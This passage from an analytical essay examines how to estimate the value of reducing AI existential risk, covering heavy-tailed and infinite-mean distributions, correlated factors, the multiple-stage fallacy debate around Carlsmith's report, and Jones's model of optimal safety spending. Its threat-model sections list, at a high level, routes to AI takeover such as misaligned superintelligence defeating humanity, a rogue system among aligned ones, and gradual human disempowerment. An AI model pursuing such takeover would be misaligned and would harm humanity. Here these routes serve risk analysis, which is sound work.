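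Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, reports a colleague's calculations of the value of the future under different assumptions about risk and growth. In one scenario, the colleague, Arvo Muñoz Morán, assumed that humanity is in a "time of perils", a period of high risk that later falls to a low level, and then grows with the cube of time. This future is worth 110 million times as much as one in which risk and population stay constant. Someone who gives the first scenario a one-in-a-million chance, and is otherwise sure of the second, should value the future at 111 times the constant scenario, with 99% of the value coming from the one-in-a-million chance. If the chance is one in a billion, the favourable scenario adds only 11%. Clatterbuck had no information to distinguish between such probabilities.

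### How the shape of the tail matters

Two distributions can look equally concentrated but behave very differently at more extreme values. The following table compares the programme's lognormal product with a log-uniform distribution and a power law. The log-uniform distribution runs from 10^23 to 10^54 future lives, and *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective* uses it for the size of the future. In the power law, the chance of exceeding *x* is proportional to 1/*x*^α, with α = 1.16, which matches the saying that 20% of causes produce 80% of results.

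| Part of the distribution | Lognormal | Log-uniform | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 87% of the mean | 99.9% | 73% |
| Top 1% | 54% | 51% | 53% |
| Top 0.1% | 25% | 7% | 38% |
| Top millionth | 1% | 0.007% | 15% |

In all three distributions, the top 1% of values contribute about half of the mean. The log-uniform distribution has a fixed upper limit, so its very highest draws are only slightly larger than those just below them. About 350,000 draws are enough to estimate its mean to within 1%.

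The mean of the log-uniform distribution depends almost entirely on the upper limit. With lower limit *a* and upper limit *b*, the mean is (*b* − *a*)/ln(*b*/*a*), which here gives 1.4 × 10^52 lives. Lowering the bottom limit from 10^23 lives to a single life would reduce the mean by only 43%. The upper limit assumes that digital people use all the resources humanity could ever reach. It could be 10^30 times as high if civilisation waited for the universe to cool, since computation takes less energy at low temperatures. The mean would then rise by a factor of about 5 × 10^29. An estimator who is unsure which upper limit to use has no usable estimate of the mean, however many draws the simulation makes.

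The power law has no upper limit, and its far tail accounts for much more of the mean. For a power law that starts at 1, *Point Process-based Monte Carlo estimation* (2014) gives the variance of a simulated mean after *N* draws as α/(*N*(α − 2)(α − 1)²). The standard deviation of a single draw is therefore 0.6 times the mean if α is 3, and 2.2 times if α is 2.1. The formula divides by zero at α = 2, and the standard deviation is infinite whenever α is 2 or less. More draws still reduce the error as long as α is above 1, but very slowly. With α = 1.16, it takes about 16 million times as many draws to make the error ten times smaller.

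Most people making these estimates choose a lognormal distribution without considering whether the tail might be heavier or have an upper limit. They can seldom settle this with data on ordinary outcomes, because the three shapes differ mainly in events so rare that nobody has observed enough of them to estimate their frequency.

### Means that do not exist

If α is 1 or less, the mean of a power law is infinite. A simulation will still produce an average, but that average tends to grow with the number of draws.

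Such distributions can arise from harmless-looking assumptions. Suppose humanity faces a constant risk of extinction each year, and an estimator thinks this risk is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1%. If the risk is *r*, humanity lasts 1/*r* years on average. The median time until extinction is about 160 years, but the mean is infinite, because very small values of *r* imply enormous times and are not improbable enough to offset them. The chance of lasting more than *t* years is roughly 100/*t* for large *t*, which is a power law with α = 1. In a simulation, every tenfold increase in the number of draws would add about 230 years to the typical average of the simulated times.

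If population also grows with the cube of time, the number of years lived is proportional to the fourth power of humanity's lifespan, and α falls to 1/4. Shiller suspects that the expected value of surviving into the far future is infinite, if it is defined at all. It could be undefined if the future might be either extremely good or extremely bad, because infinite positive and negative parts have no defined sum.

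Standard methods stop working when the mean is infinite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reviews cases from insurance and finance, including one in which a common measure of how much capital a firm should hold becomes infinite. Diversification can also increase risk. *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026) cites the result that an insurer that spreads its exposure over several independent power-law losses with infinite means is more likely to exceed any given loss than one that takes on a single such loss. In estimates of AI risk, an infinite mean would make every project with some chance of improving humanity's survival equally valuable, whether it cost a thousand dollars or a billion.

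The reduction in risk cannot have an infinite mean, because a probability cannot fall by more than 100 percentage points. The mean can be infinite when an estimator multiplies the reduction by the size of the future, or divides by a reduction that might be zero. A single draw with no effect makes the mean cost per DALY infinite, which is another reason to calculate benefits per dollar, as Shiller prefers.

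### Does probability fall as fast as the payoff grows?

Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter on Rethink Priorities' post, thought that its defaults undervalued work on the long-term future by a factor of more than 10^20. In his view, getting through the time of perils would give humanity the equivalent of 10^70 happy lives. Multiplying that number by a moderately low probability still leaves an enormous value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had reasoned similarly in a passage quoted in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective*. Bostrom gave a 1% chance to a future of 10^52 lives and concluded that removing a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point of risk was worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. The post quoting him points out that the product is actually 10^21 times a billion lives. The payoff was so large that an arithmetic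 error of ten orders of magnitude did not affect his overall conclusion.

Grilo replied to Stein-Perlman that people notice the size of the payoff and neglect how small its probability might be. With 10 billion people alive per century, 10^70 lives would take 10^60 centuries, so the risk per century would have to fall to about 10^-60. Most people have no feel for such probabilities and may well assign similar chances to 10^50 and 10^70 lives because both seem very large. Under a power law with α = 1, Grilo noted, the probability density at 10^70 is 10^-40 times the density at 10^50.

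That comparison exaggerates the fall in probability, because density measures probability per additional life, and there are 10^20 times as many possible values around 10^70 as around 10^50. When α is 1, a future of roughly 10^70 lives is 10^-20 times as likely as one of roughly 10^50, but its payoff is 10^20 times as large, so the two contribute equally to the mean. The largest futures contribute little to the mean if α is higher than 1, and almost all of it if α is lower.

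Stein-Perlman did not accept that the probability declines smoothly. He was fairly confident that the risk would be practically zero once humanity reached technological maturity, and expected a population far above 10 billion. One reason to take this view seriously is that no single disaster could reach everyone if people settled many distant stars, so a civilisation that survives the first few centuries of expansion might survive almost anything. The distribution would then have a hump at the highest values instead of a long decline. Grilo countered that there is almost no evidence for such a judgement. Grilo also argued that the main alternative to a power law, a log-uniform distribution, has an upper limit that is hard to define and largely determines the mean.

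Grilo is right that ignorance does not justify giving 10^50 and 10^70 lives similar probabilities, but it does not justify assuming a power law either. To keep the expected size of the future modest, one would have to be almost certain that the distribution has no extra probability concentrated at very large numbers of lives, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of 10^70 lives adds 10^61 lives to the expected value. Grilo accepts that the expected value is astronomical, at 10^15 lives or more. His main doubt is whether anyone can increase it much.

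Grilo's later post develops that doubt. Preventing extinction in the next few years makes the worst futures less likely and other futures more likely, but he expects the probability to shift mostly to futures that are only slightly better, such as one in which humanity dies out a little later. If the gain in probability declines exponentially with the value *v* of the future, that gain adds an amount to the mean proportional to *v* × e^-*v*, which is practically zero for any astronomical *v*.

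This argument depends entirely on the exponential decline, which is far too steep. Grilo measures *v* in single lives, so a gain of 1,000 lives would already carry a factor of e^-1000, or about 10^-434, which would make saving a village virtually impossible. Readers of the post also objected that reaching the far future requires surviving every year on the way. The probability of getting there is the product of the yearly chances of survival. Raising one of them by 1% raises the product by 1%, unless the project also makes later years more dangerous, as it might if it only postponed a disaster. But Grilo would need a reason to think that later dangers grow by just enough to cancel the gain.

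The dispute matters a great deal for comparing AI safety with causes such as malaria nets, though less than the factor of 10^20 suggests. Stein-Perlman agreed that the true ratio between causes is far smaller, because saving lives today also affects the distant future in ways the model omits. The dispute matters much less for choosing between two AI safety projects that would both prevent extinction, since a funder can compare those in microdooms.

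### Ways to avoid simulating the tail

Someone who only wants the mean can often calculate it directly, as with the illustrative programme. A commenter asked why Rethink Priorities had not done something similar, since its model was essentially a product of a few distributions. Shiller answered that a direct calculation "will work until it doesn't, and then it won't work at all", and that the team did not want to restrict what it could add later. Some parts of the model, such as how the time until extinction changes across several periods of risk, looked hard to calculate directly.

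Dickens, who had worked on the model as a contractor, later wrote code for both approaches in his spare time. The exact simplifications were fairly easy to code. The numerical methods, which add up probabilities over a fine grid of values instead of drawing values at random, were much harder because a general tool must handle many awkward cases. He did not connect his code to the model because much of the existing software required every distribution to be a list of random draws.

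Simulating only some of the factors can also save a lot of computation. If only the mean matters, users can multiply by the average effect of the chance events instead of simulating them, including the 97.3% chance of no effect. With the large project's defaults, that average is 1.65% of the full benefit. This gives the same mean without the zeros and random changes of sign, but users no longer see how often the project fails.

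When simulation is unavoidable, importance sampling draws the influential values more often. It samples from a different distribution and corrects for the oversampling by multiplying each result by a weight, the true probability of the draw divided by its probability under the new distribution. For the illustrative programme, the ideal choice is the shifted bell curve from the derivation above, centred on 357 microdooms instead of 1. The weights then exactly cancel the differences between draws, so every weighted draw equals 18.9 microdooms. Simulation is unnecessary in that case, but a similar shift still works well when the factors have caps or awkward shapes. *Safe Start* (2026) also recommends splitting, in which the simulation repeatedly copies the draws that have come closest to the rare outcome and continues from those copies. For suitable problems, these methods reduce the number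 of draws needed for an event of probability *p* from roughly 1/*p* to a number that grows only with the logarithm of 1/*p*.

A badly chosen sampling distribution may be no better than plain simulation. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) puts the number of draws required at about e^*D*, where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the sampling distribution is from the target distribution. Plain simulation of a lognormal mean is a special case, in which e^*D* equals the ratio of the mean to the median. With ten factors like the programme's, that is about 18,000 draws. This threshold is rough and doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the largest 1 in 18,000 values still contribute 71% of the mean.

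Judged by the standard error, the same ten factors require many more draws. It takes 324 million for the typical error to be as small as the mean. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that measures based on variance are sensitive to rare, very large weights, while the divergence is less sensitive because it averages the logarithms of the weights. Most runs are closer to the truth than the standard error implies, and a few are far too high.

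None of these techniques helps an estimator decide how heavy the tail should be. Rethink Priorities now lets users of a newer model give the tail less weight. Its *Methodology* describes "skeptical profiles", one of which counts results up to the 97.5th percentile in full and gives those above it less and less weight. Rethink Priorities calls the threshold a judgement call and says that a different one would have produced different results. In the illustrative programme, results above the 97.5th percentile contribute 68% of the mean, compared with 78% for those above the 95th and 54% for those above the 99th.

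## How dependence between factors changes the result

The mean of 18.9 microdooms for the illustrative programme holds only if its three factors are independent, and they may well not be. Someone who learned that alignment is harder than expected would probably raise their estimate of the probability of catastrophe and lower their estimate of the share of that risk that safety work could remove. Such dependence changes the mean of the product even if every factor keeps the same median and 90% interval.

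The mean of the product of two factors is the product of their means plus their covariance, as Bohrnstedt and Goldberger showed. The covariance is the average, over all possible cases, of one factor's difference from its mean multiplied by the other's.

### Two equally likely worlds

Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, with these consequences:

| | Probability of catastrophe | Share that safety work could remove | Reduction in percentage points |
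|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 2% | 30% | 0.6 |
| Alignment is hard | 50% | 2% | 1.0 |
| Mean | 26% | 16% | 0.8 |

Multiplying the two means gives 26% × 16%, or 4.16 percentage points. The true mean is 0.8, and the product is no higher than 1.0 in either world. In each world, one factor is 24 points from its mean and the other is 14 points from its mean in the opposite direction, so the covariance is −0.24 × 0.14, or −3.36 percentage points. Adding this to 4.16 gives 0.8. A programme responsible for removing 0.1% of the removable risk would therefore reduce risk by 8 microdooms, not 41.6.

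The difficulty of alignment could plausibly explain these numbers. If alignment is easy, developers will solve most of it as part of their normal work, and further research can fix much of what remains. If it is hard, the danger is large and research barely reduces it. Shiller gave a similar reason for doubting that extra money would help.

But the removable share could instead rise with the risk. The risk might be high because developers skip precautions that are known to work, in which case a campaign or a law could remove a large share of it. A low risk might mean that people have already taken the easy precautions, so that only problems that are hard to fix remain. With the same four numbers, this would pair a 2% risk with a 2% removable share and a 50% risk with a 30% share. The mean reduction would be 7.52 percentage points, more than nine times as high as before. Each factor has the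 same distribution in both cases, so even perfect knowledge of those distributions would not show which case applies.

### The illustrative programme with correlated factors

For lognormal factors it is easiest to describe dependence by ρ, the correlation between their logarithms, which runs from −1 to 1. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of each pair. The programme has three pairs of factors. If every pair has the same correlation, the variance of the product's logarithm is

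3σ² + 6ρσ² = 3σ²(1 + 2ρ)

The median stays at one microdoom. The mean of a lognormal is e^(variance/2) times its median, so the programme's mean is 18.9^(1 + 2ρ) microdooms.

| Correlation ρ | 90% interval: factor above and below the median | Mean (microdooms) | Mean with factors capped at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 17 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| 0 | 54 | 18.9 | 16.3 |
| 0.25 | 132 | 82 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 281 | 357 | 145 |
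| 1 | 1,000 | 6,760 | 595 |

In the last row, the factors always rise and fall together, so multiplying the ends of their intervals gives the correct interval for the product. However, the pairwise correlations among three factors cannot all be below −0.5, because two factors that both tend to fall when the third rises will also tend to rise and fall together.

For factors this uncertain, a correlation of −0.25 between their logarithms lowers the mean of their product by more than three quarters. The corresponding correlation between the factors themselves is only −0.06, which most people would treat as zero.

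Positive correlation between the factors makes impossible values, such as probabilities above 100%, contribute much more to the mean. With a correlation of 0.5, half of the uncapped mean comes from draws in which the programme lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 12.8 percentage points. A typical draw at that threshold has a 252% probability of catastrophe, a 101% avoidable share and a programme that removes 5% of the avoidable risk. Capping the factors therefore removes 59% of the mean, compared with 14% when they are independent. The capped mean is still about nine times as high as it is without correlation, so the estimator has to account for the correlation even after capping the factors.

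### Keeping each person's answers together

Randomly mixing people's answers, as in Bates's synthetic estimates, removes any dependence between the answers. A commenter on Bates's essay illustrated the effect with two imaginary forecasters. Aida gives 10% for each of six steps to catastrophe, and Bjorn gives 99%. Multiplying the steps gives an overall probability of one in a million for Aida and 94% for Bjorn, and the average is 47%.

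If a simulation instead picks each of the six answers at random from Aida or Bjorn, the average answer at each step is 54.5%, and the mean of the product is 0.545^6, or 2.6%. More than half of that mean comes from the one combination in 64 that takes all six answers from Bjorn.

The 47% estimate suits someone who thinks either Aida or Bjorn is right about everything but has no idea which, while 2.6% suits someone who would toss a separate coin at each step to decide whom to believe. Bates preferred the geometric mean of the two forecasters' odds, which gives 0.4%. That is far too low for anyone who gives Bjorn an even chance of being right.

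Another commenter suggested checking the real survey by multiplying each respondent's own six answers and comparing the results with the synthetic estimates. The two sets should look much the same if people's answers to different steps were unrelated, but the mean rose from 9.65% to 17.3% when each person's answers stayed together, and the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to 2.3%. Missing answers account for some of the difference, and with only 42 respondents, chance could account for more. However, Bates also found more correlation between the steps than chance would produce. Most of it involved the difficulty of alignment, and more of the correlations were positive than negative. The small group of people who had reviewed Carlsmith's report showed a similar pattern, with 13 of the 15 pairs of steps positively correlated.

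Bates thought an error of about half was tolerable when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. That is fair for someone who only wants to know whether the risk is nearer 10% or 0.1%. But the essay was meant to move the Future Fund away from its estimate of 15%, and a mean of 17.3% is no reason to lower that estimate.

### When a correlation should stay in the estimate

People who worry about one step may have a good reason to worry about the next. Bjorn might expect AI to improve abruptly, which would leave less time to notice misalignment and to contain an escaped system, so both steps would be more likely in the same worlds. Bates gave the example that if the first AGI is a simulated human brain, it may arrive at a different time and also be easier to align. Mixing answers from different people discards this knowledge.

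Alternatively, Bjorn might be gloomy and Aida cheerful. If their temperaments bias their answers by the same amount in opposite directions, the truth at each step lies near the middle. It is then right to average their answers to each step before multiplying, and to ignore the correlation between each person's answers, which only reflects temperament.

Usually nobody knows whether the errors cancel. Suppose six steps are each given a probability of about 50%, but all six estimates could be too low or too high together, so that the correct figure for every step is equally likely to be 40%, 50% or 60%. The mean of the product is then 2.2%, while multiplying the averages gives 1.6%, because uncertainty about a shared bias makes the factors correlated.

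Carlsmith raised a related point in an exchange with Nate Soares, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He doubts that the difficulty of alignment has much to do with when advanced AI arrives, but the two could be linked in his own beliefs, because each bears on whether Yudkowsky is right about AI in general. That kind of link matters as much to an estimate as a physical one, because the distributions describe what the estimator believes, and evidence about one factor would change the estimator's beliefs about the other.

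One way to test whether an estimate should include a correlation is to imagine that the first step has happened. If this would make Bjorn more credible about the other five, his answers should be multiplied together before they are averaged with Aida's. If both forecasters start with equal weight, Bjorn's weight rises to 91% after the first step, because he gave it 99% and Aida gave it 10%. The probabilities of the six steps, each given that the earlier ones have happened, are then 54.5%, 90.8%, 98.1%, 98.9%, 99.0% and 99.0%. Their product is 47%, the same as the average of the two forecasters' totals.

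### The multiple-stage fallacy

Using 54.5% at all six steps is an example of what Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy in 2016. Someone lists several stages that must all happen, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get a very small number. Yudkowsky's main example was an August 2015 forecast by the American statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave each stage 50% and put the overall chance at 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Prediction markets put the chance of passing the last two at 74%, whereas Silver's figures implied 25%.

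Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably pictured the later stages as they looked in 2015, rather than as they would look after Trump had won the earlier ones. This mistake is hard to avoid even for someone who knows that the probabilities should be conditional, because imagining a surprise changes people's minds less than seeing it happen. People also prefer moderate probabilities, so adding stages lowers the final probability almost automatically, and a sceptic will be tempted to add more. Some of the listed stages may not be necessary, because there may be other ways to reach the outcome.

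Yudkowsky argues that warnings about overconfidence make the problem worse. According to the wiki article *multiple stage fallacy*, the market price implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then surviving the party convention. A forecaster who proposed those numbers without citing a market would have sounded rash.

Silver later admitted that "we basically got the Republican race wrong" (quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*), but the market price does not prove that 2% was too low in August 2015. A 2% chance overall is compatible with a 74% chance at the last two stages if the first four had a combined chance of 2.7%, or about 41% each. The price does show that the stages were not six separate coin tosses. If each stage has a 50% chance on its own, the chance of passing all six is 1.6% if they are independent and 50% if Trump either passes them all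 or fails them all.

Soares made the same complaint about Carlsmith's report. If people try to be reasonably uncertain about each step, *n* steps push the answer towards 1 in 2^*n*, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's estimates of about 5% lie between these, and Soares feared that they came mostly from the format. He thought the later conditional probabilities should become so extreme that splitting the argument further would hardly lower the overall probability, as happens with Aida and Bjorn. His own figures for Carlsmith's steps still gave 77% with three steps and 69% with six, which he took as a sign that he had not fully corrected for the problem either.

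### In defence of multiplying

The dispute is about whether people can estimate conditional probabilities, since multiplying them is mathematically valid. Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Cryonics means freezing people when they die, in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps going well. For example, he thought the cost of simulating a brain was unlikely to prevent a revival, since a society that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers.

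Kaufman accepted that it is hard to react to imagined successes as strongly as to real ones. He also admitted that his first version had too many categories of "other" problems, which together gave a 75% chance of failure, and he had reduced them. But he thought listing the steps usually helps, because people notice obstacles they would forget if they guessed the total directly. Businesses successfully use the method to predict how many of the people who see an advertisement will buy something. On Kaufman's Facebook page, someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

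The business example is weaker support for AI estimates than it seems. A shop can measure the conditional probability that someone who puts an item in their basket goes on to pay, using data from thousands of customers who completed the earlier steps. But nobody has observed a world in which the first four steps to an AI catastrophe have happened. On the other side, Yudkowsky offered as examples one forecast that went wrong and one about cryonics that nobody can check yet. Neither side has tested how often the method gives answers that are too low.

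A more recent exchange shows what separates them in practice. In *against if anyone builds it everyone dies*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimates the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone:

| Step, assuming those above it | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone builds superintelligent AI that can act by itself | 90% |
| Ordinary training fails to align it | 30% |
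| Better alignment methods fail too | 30% |
| No alarming near miss makes people shut it down in time | 40% |
| The AI is capable of defeating humanity | 80% |
| Product | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy, on the grounds that each of his probabilities assumes the earlier safeguards have failed. Max Harms, an alignment researcher, replied that saying this doesn't guarantee that the estimates were actually made that way. He objected especially to Bentham's Bulldog's remark that an "outside view" leaves considerable uncertainty at each step. Leaving some uncertainty at every step can produce alarming answers just as easily. If humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and 99% seems like a modest guess for its chance in any one year, the chance that superintelligence kills everyone is 63%.

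The second and third rows are correlated because both depend on how difficult alignment is. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each approach has a 5% chance of failing if it is easy and a 55% chance if it is hard. Each approach then fails 30% of the time, but both fail together 15% of the time, rather than the 9% expected if the failures were independent. If ordinary training fails, the chance that better methods also fail is 51%. Using this figure in the table raises the total from 2.6% to 4.4%.

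Bentham's Bulldog's 30% may already account for the failure of ordinary training. If so, he must think better methods would fail less than 30% of the time when he does not know how ordinary training turned out. A simple check is to ask an estimator for both numbers. If they are the same, either the two steps are unrelated or the estimator has not taken the earlier one into account.

### Routes outside the list

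Carlsmith's model is conjunctive, so catastrophe requires all of its steps. In a disjunctive model, any one of several routes is enough. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 minus the product of their chances of not happening. Six such routes with a 10% chance each give a 47% chance of catastrophe.

When there are several alternative routes, positive dependence lowers the total probability. If the same hidden cause would trigger all six routes or none, the total is only 10%. So treating factors as independent when they tend to occur together makes a chain of required steps look too unlikely and a list of alternative routes look too likely. Someone who argues that disaster could happen in many ways can make the same error as someone who lists too many required stages, though people seldom write the numbers down.

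To counter the bias, Soares recommended also building a conjunctive argument for the opposite outcome. In his example, humanity survives until 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and competently. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% (not Soares's own figures) would put the chance of survival at 22.5%. Carlsmith correctly objected that humanity might survive without all three, but the exercise is still useful. A person who accepted both 22.5% for survival and Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe would leave 72.5% of the probability unexplained, so at least one of the two arguments must leave out some routes to its outcome.

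People disagree about how much Carlsmith's list misses. He thought that nearly every story of an AI takeover includes most of his steps, and that the exceptions probably did not account for most of the risk. One exception he and Soares discussed was an AI that nobody would have found attractive to deploy, but that someone deploys by accident. Harms lists several routes that Bentham's Bulldog's five steps leave out: people misusing an obedient AI, a single rogue system among many aligned ones, and a gradual loss of human influence with no dramatic takeover. Bentham's Bulldog had estimated some of these separately, putting the chance of extinction or disempowerment from other uses of AI at about 8%.

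Anyone who adds a missing source of risk to an estimate of risk reduction also needs to revise the share of total risk that the work could remove. Suppose an estimate for an alignment project starts with a 5% risk from misaligned AI and assumes the research could remove 2% of that risk, a benefit of 0.1 percentage points. The estimator then adds another 5% for deliberate misuse, which alignment research does not affect. The total risk doubles to 10%, but the share that research could remove falls to 1%, so the benefit stays at 0.1 percentage points. Leaving the share at 2% would wrongly double the estimated benefit to 0.2 percentage points.

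### A correlation that reverses the sign

Dependence between factors can change the sign of an estimate, not just its size, if a project might also do harm. Rethink Priorities warned that correlations missing from its model could be decisive. If projects to reduce existential risk are more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity would spread quickly through space, their expected value could be massively negative.

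The model's default settings for a large AI project are a 1.9% chance of lowering the risk, a 0.8% chance of raising it, and a harm 30% as large as the benefit. Suppose that humanity spreads quickly in one future out of five, and that such a future is worth 1,000 times as much as a slow one. If both chances are the same in fast and slow futures, the project's expected value is about +3.3, where 1 is the value of a full success in a slow future. Now suppose that any effect the project has in fast futures is harmful, and that it backfires less often in slow ones, so that the overall chances are still 1.9% and 0.8%. The expected value is then −1.6.

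The team proposed no reason why backfiring and rapid expansion should go together. A project might accidentally speed up the development of very capable AI, which would make both more likely. But it is also easy to invent the opposite story, in which projects work best in the futures that matter most. Rethink Priorities concluded that people should hesitate to accept the model's results casually, but that without a specific correlation to add, independence might be the best available assumption. Assuming independence is sensible when nobody has a reason to expect a correlation, but less so for a link with an obvious possible cause, such as the one between the size of the risk and how hard it is to remove.

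### Ways to model dependence

When a shared cause is known, the clearest solution is to make it a separate factor, as Carlsmith recommended to Soares. An estimate for Aida and Bjorn would start with the probability that Bjorn is right and then cover the six steps. Doing so also exposes inconsistent assumptions. Suppose the difficulty of alignment explains a quarter of the variance in the logarithm of each of the illustrative programme's factors. If greater difficulty raises the probability of catastrophe and lowers both the avoidable share and the programme's part, the probability has a correlation of −0.25 with each of the other two factors, which have a correlation of +0.25 with each other. The mean is then 11.6 microdooms. It could fall to 4.3 only if all three correlations were negative, which a single cause cannot produce.

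Using scenarios is a rougher version of the same idea. The estimator picks a few scenarios, such as easy and hard alignment, gives each a probability, multiplies the factors within each one, and averages the results, weighted by those probabilities. This needs no formula for correlation, and other people can easily see and dispute the assumptions. However, factors can still be correlated within a scenario, and each scenario needs its own full set of guesses.

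A simulation with continuous distributions can use a copula, a function that specifies how factors move together without changing any factor's own distribution. With the common Gaussian copula, the computer draws correlated values from a bell curve, converts each into a percentile, and looks up the value at that percentile in the factor's own distribution. One factor can then have a beta distribution and another a lognormal, and both keep their intended medians and intervals. If all the factors are lognormal, the result is the same as in the table of correlations above.

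The choice of copula matters because rare extreme draws contribute so much to the mean. With a Gaussian copula and a correlation of 0.5, a draw in the top 1% for one factor has about a 13% chance of also being in the top 1% for the other. For the top 0.1%, the chance is only about 5%, so the dependence weakens in the extremes, where it would raise the mean most. Other copulas, such as one based on Student's *t*-distribution, make extremes coincide more often. Even data on ordinary outcomes, which estimates of AI risk lack, would hardly distinguish between these copulas.

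Someone making an estimate still has to choose the correlation, and few people have an intuition for the correlation between two logarithms. An easier question is what median they would give for the avoidable share if they learned that the probability of catastrophe was 50%, the top of its 90% interval in the illustrative programme. If they would still say 2%, they are treating the two factors as independent. An answer of 1.1% implies a correlation of −0.25, and 6.3% implies +0.5.

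## From an uncertain product to a funding decision

Suppose a funder can spend $10 million on either the illustrative programme or a pandemic project that would avert exactly 10 microdooms. If the programme's three factors are independent, its median effect is one microdoom and it has only a 17% chance of averting more than 10. But its mean effect is 18.9 microdooms, and a funder who wants the lowest probability of catastrophe should choose it, because that probability falls by the mean. The median and the 17% help predict how the choice will look in hindsight, but they shouldn't affect it. The correlation between the factors should, because it changes the mean. If each pair has a correlation of −0.25, the programme's mean is only 4.3 microdooms and the pandemic project is better.

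This funder needs only the mean, because both projects have a fixed size and a known cost, and the funder has to choose now. Many real decisions don't meet all of these conditions.

### How much to spend

Deciding how much to spend is harder than choosing between two projects of the same size, because each extra dollar tends to remove less risk than the one before. Jones considers a typical American who gives up a share *s* of income each year to lower a one-time risk of extinction. Spending should rise until the last dollar buys only a dollar's worth of safety. At that point,

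*s* / (1 − *s*) = elasticity × remaining risk × value of life

The elasticity is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, roughly 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so the country should spend about 1.8% of its income.

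Jones's full model lets the elasticity change with spending. In his baseline case, the risk without any spending is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending one year's GDP removes half of the removable part. The risk arrives after ten years. By then a 40-year-old has used up a quarter of their remaining life, and with a discount of 1% a year the value of life falls from 180 to about 122 years of consumption. If the country spends a share *s* of GDP in each of the ten years, the remaining risk is

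1% × (0.5 + 0.5 × e^(−6.93*s*))

and the best share solves

e^(6.93*s*) = 6.93 × 0.5 × 1% × 122 × (1 − *s*)²

The term (1 − *s*)² accounts for people missing each dollar more when they have fewer left. The solution is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This share is far higher than 1.8% mainly because the elasticity at this level of spending is 0.275 rather than 0.01.

### Averaging the best answers

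Jones then drew ten million sets of inputs. The risk varied from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove from 0% to 99%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years. He calculated the best level of spending for each draw. It averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in 33% of draws, because the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective. Gilson's (2026) article about this work gives the average of slightly more than 8% as the optimal level of spending.

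However, each of those ten million answers is the best choice for someone who knows the inputs, so their average may not be the best choice under uncertainty. Suppose a town will face either a two-metre flood or no flood. The best wall is two metres high in the first case, and no wall is needed in the second. A one-metre wall, the average of the two, would cost money but wouldn't stop the flood.

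A planner who doesn't know the inputs has to pick one level of spending for all the draws. The last dollar should then bring a dollar's worth of safety on average across them. If the period is fixed at ten years and the inputs are independent, the condition is

1 / (1 − *s*)² = 0.5 × 1% × 122 × average of *a*e^(−*as*)

where *a* is −10 × ln(1 − ξ), and ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove. The planner can use the means of the removable share, the risk and the value of life, because these inputs only multiply the benefit. But ξ also affects how quickly the returns diminish, so the planner has to average over its whole distribution. The two sides are equal when *s* is about 12%. Letting the period vary as well, as Jones does, gives about 11%.

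Both figures are higher than 8.1% because the best level of spending rises much more slowly than the stakes. Doubling the risk from 1% to 2% doubles the benefit of each dollar at any given level of spending, but raises the best level only from 15.8% to 23.2%. Averaging the optima, as Jones does, therefore gives too little weight to the draws in which safety spending does the most good.

### Ten years of spending for the price of one

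All of these percentages are also too high because Jones's formula includes the benefit of ten years' spending but the cost of only one. By his figures, removing all of the removable risk would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP in each of ten years would cost 158% of one year's GDP and remove only two-thirds of that risk. In slides from August 2025, Jones notes that spending a year's GDP would lower the baseline risk from 1% to 0.75%. If a life is worth 122 years of consumption, that reduction is worth about 0.3 years of consumption, less than a third of what it costs.

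Counting the full cost means dividing the right-hand side of his equation by ten. The table keeps the other inputs at their baseline values.

| Risk without spending | Best share of GDP, Jones's formula | Best share, counting all ten years' cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0% |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

With the full cost included, spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4%. The quick estimate of 1.8% has the same problem and becomes 0.18% a year when corrected. Given the ranges in Jones's simulation and a ten-year period, a planner would get only about 58 cents' worth of safety from the first dollar, and so should spend nothing.

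Jones's claim that selfish concern alone justifies large spending against a 1% risk therefore fails in his own model. Selfish concern still justifies large spending at higher risks. At 5%, the median answer in the survey of AI researchers, the optimal spending is 8.3% of GDP a year. If the risk is 1% but people also care about one future generation as large as the present population, the optimal spending is about 2.7%.

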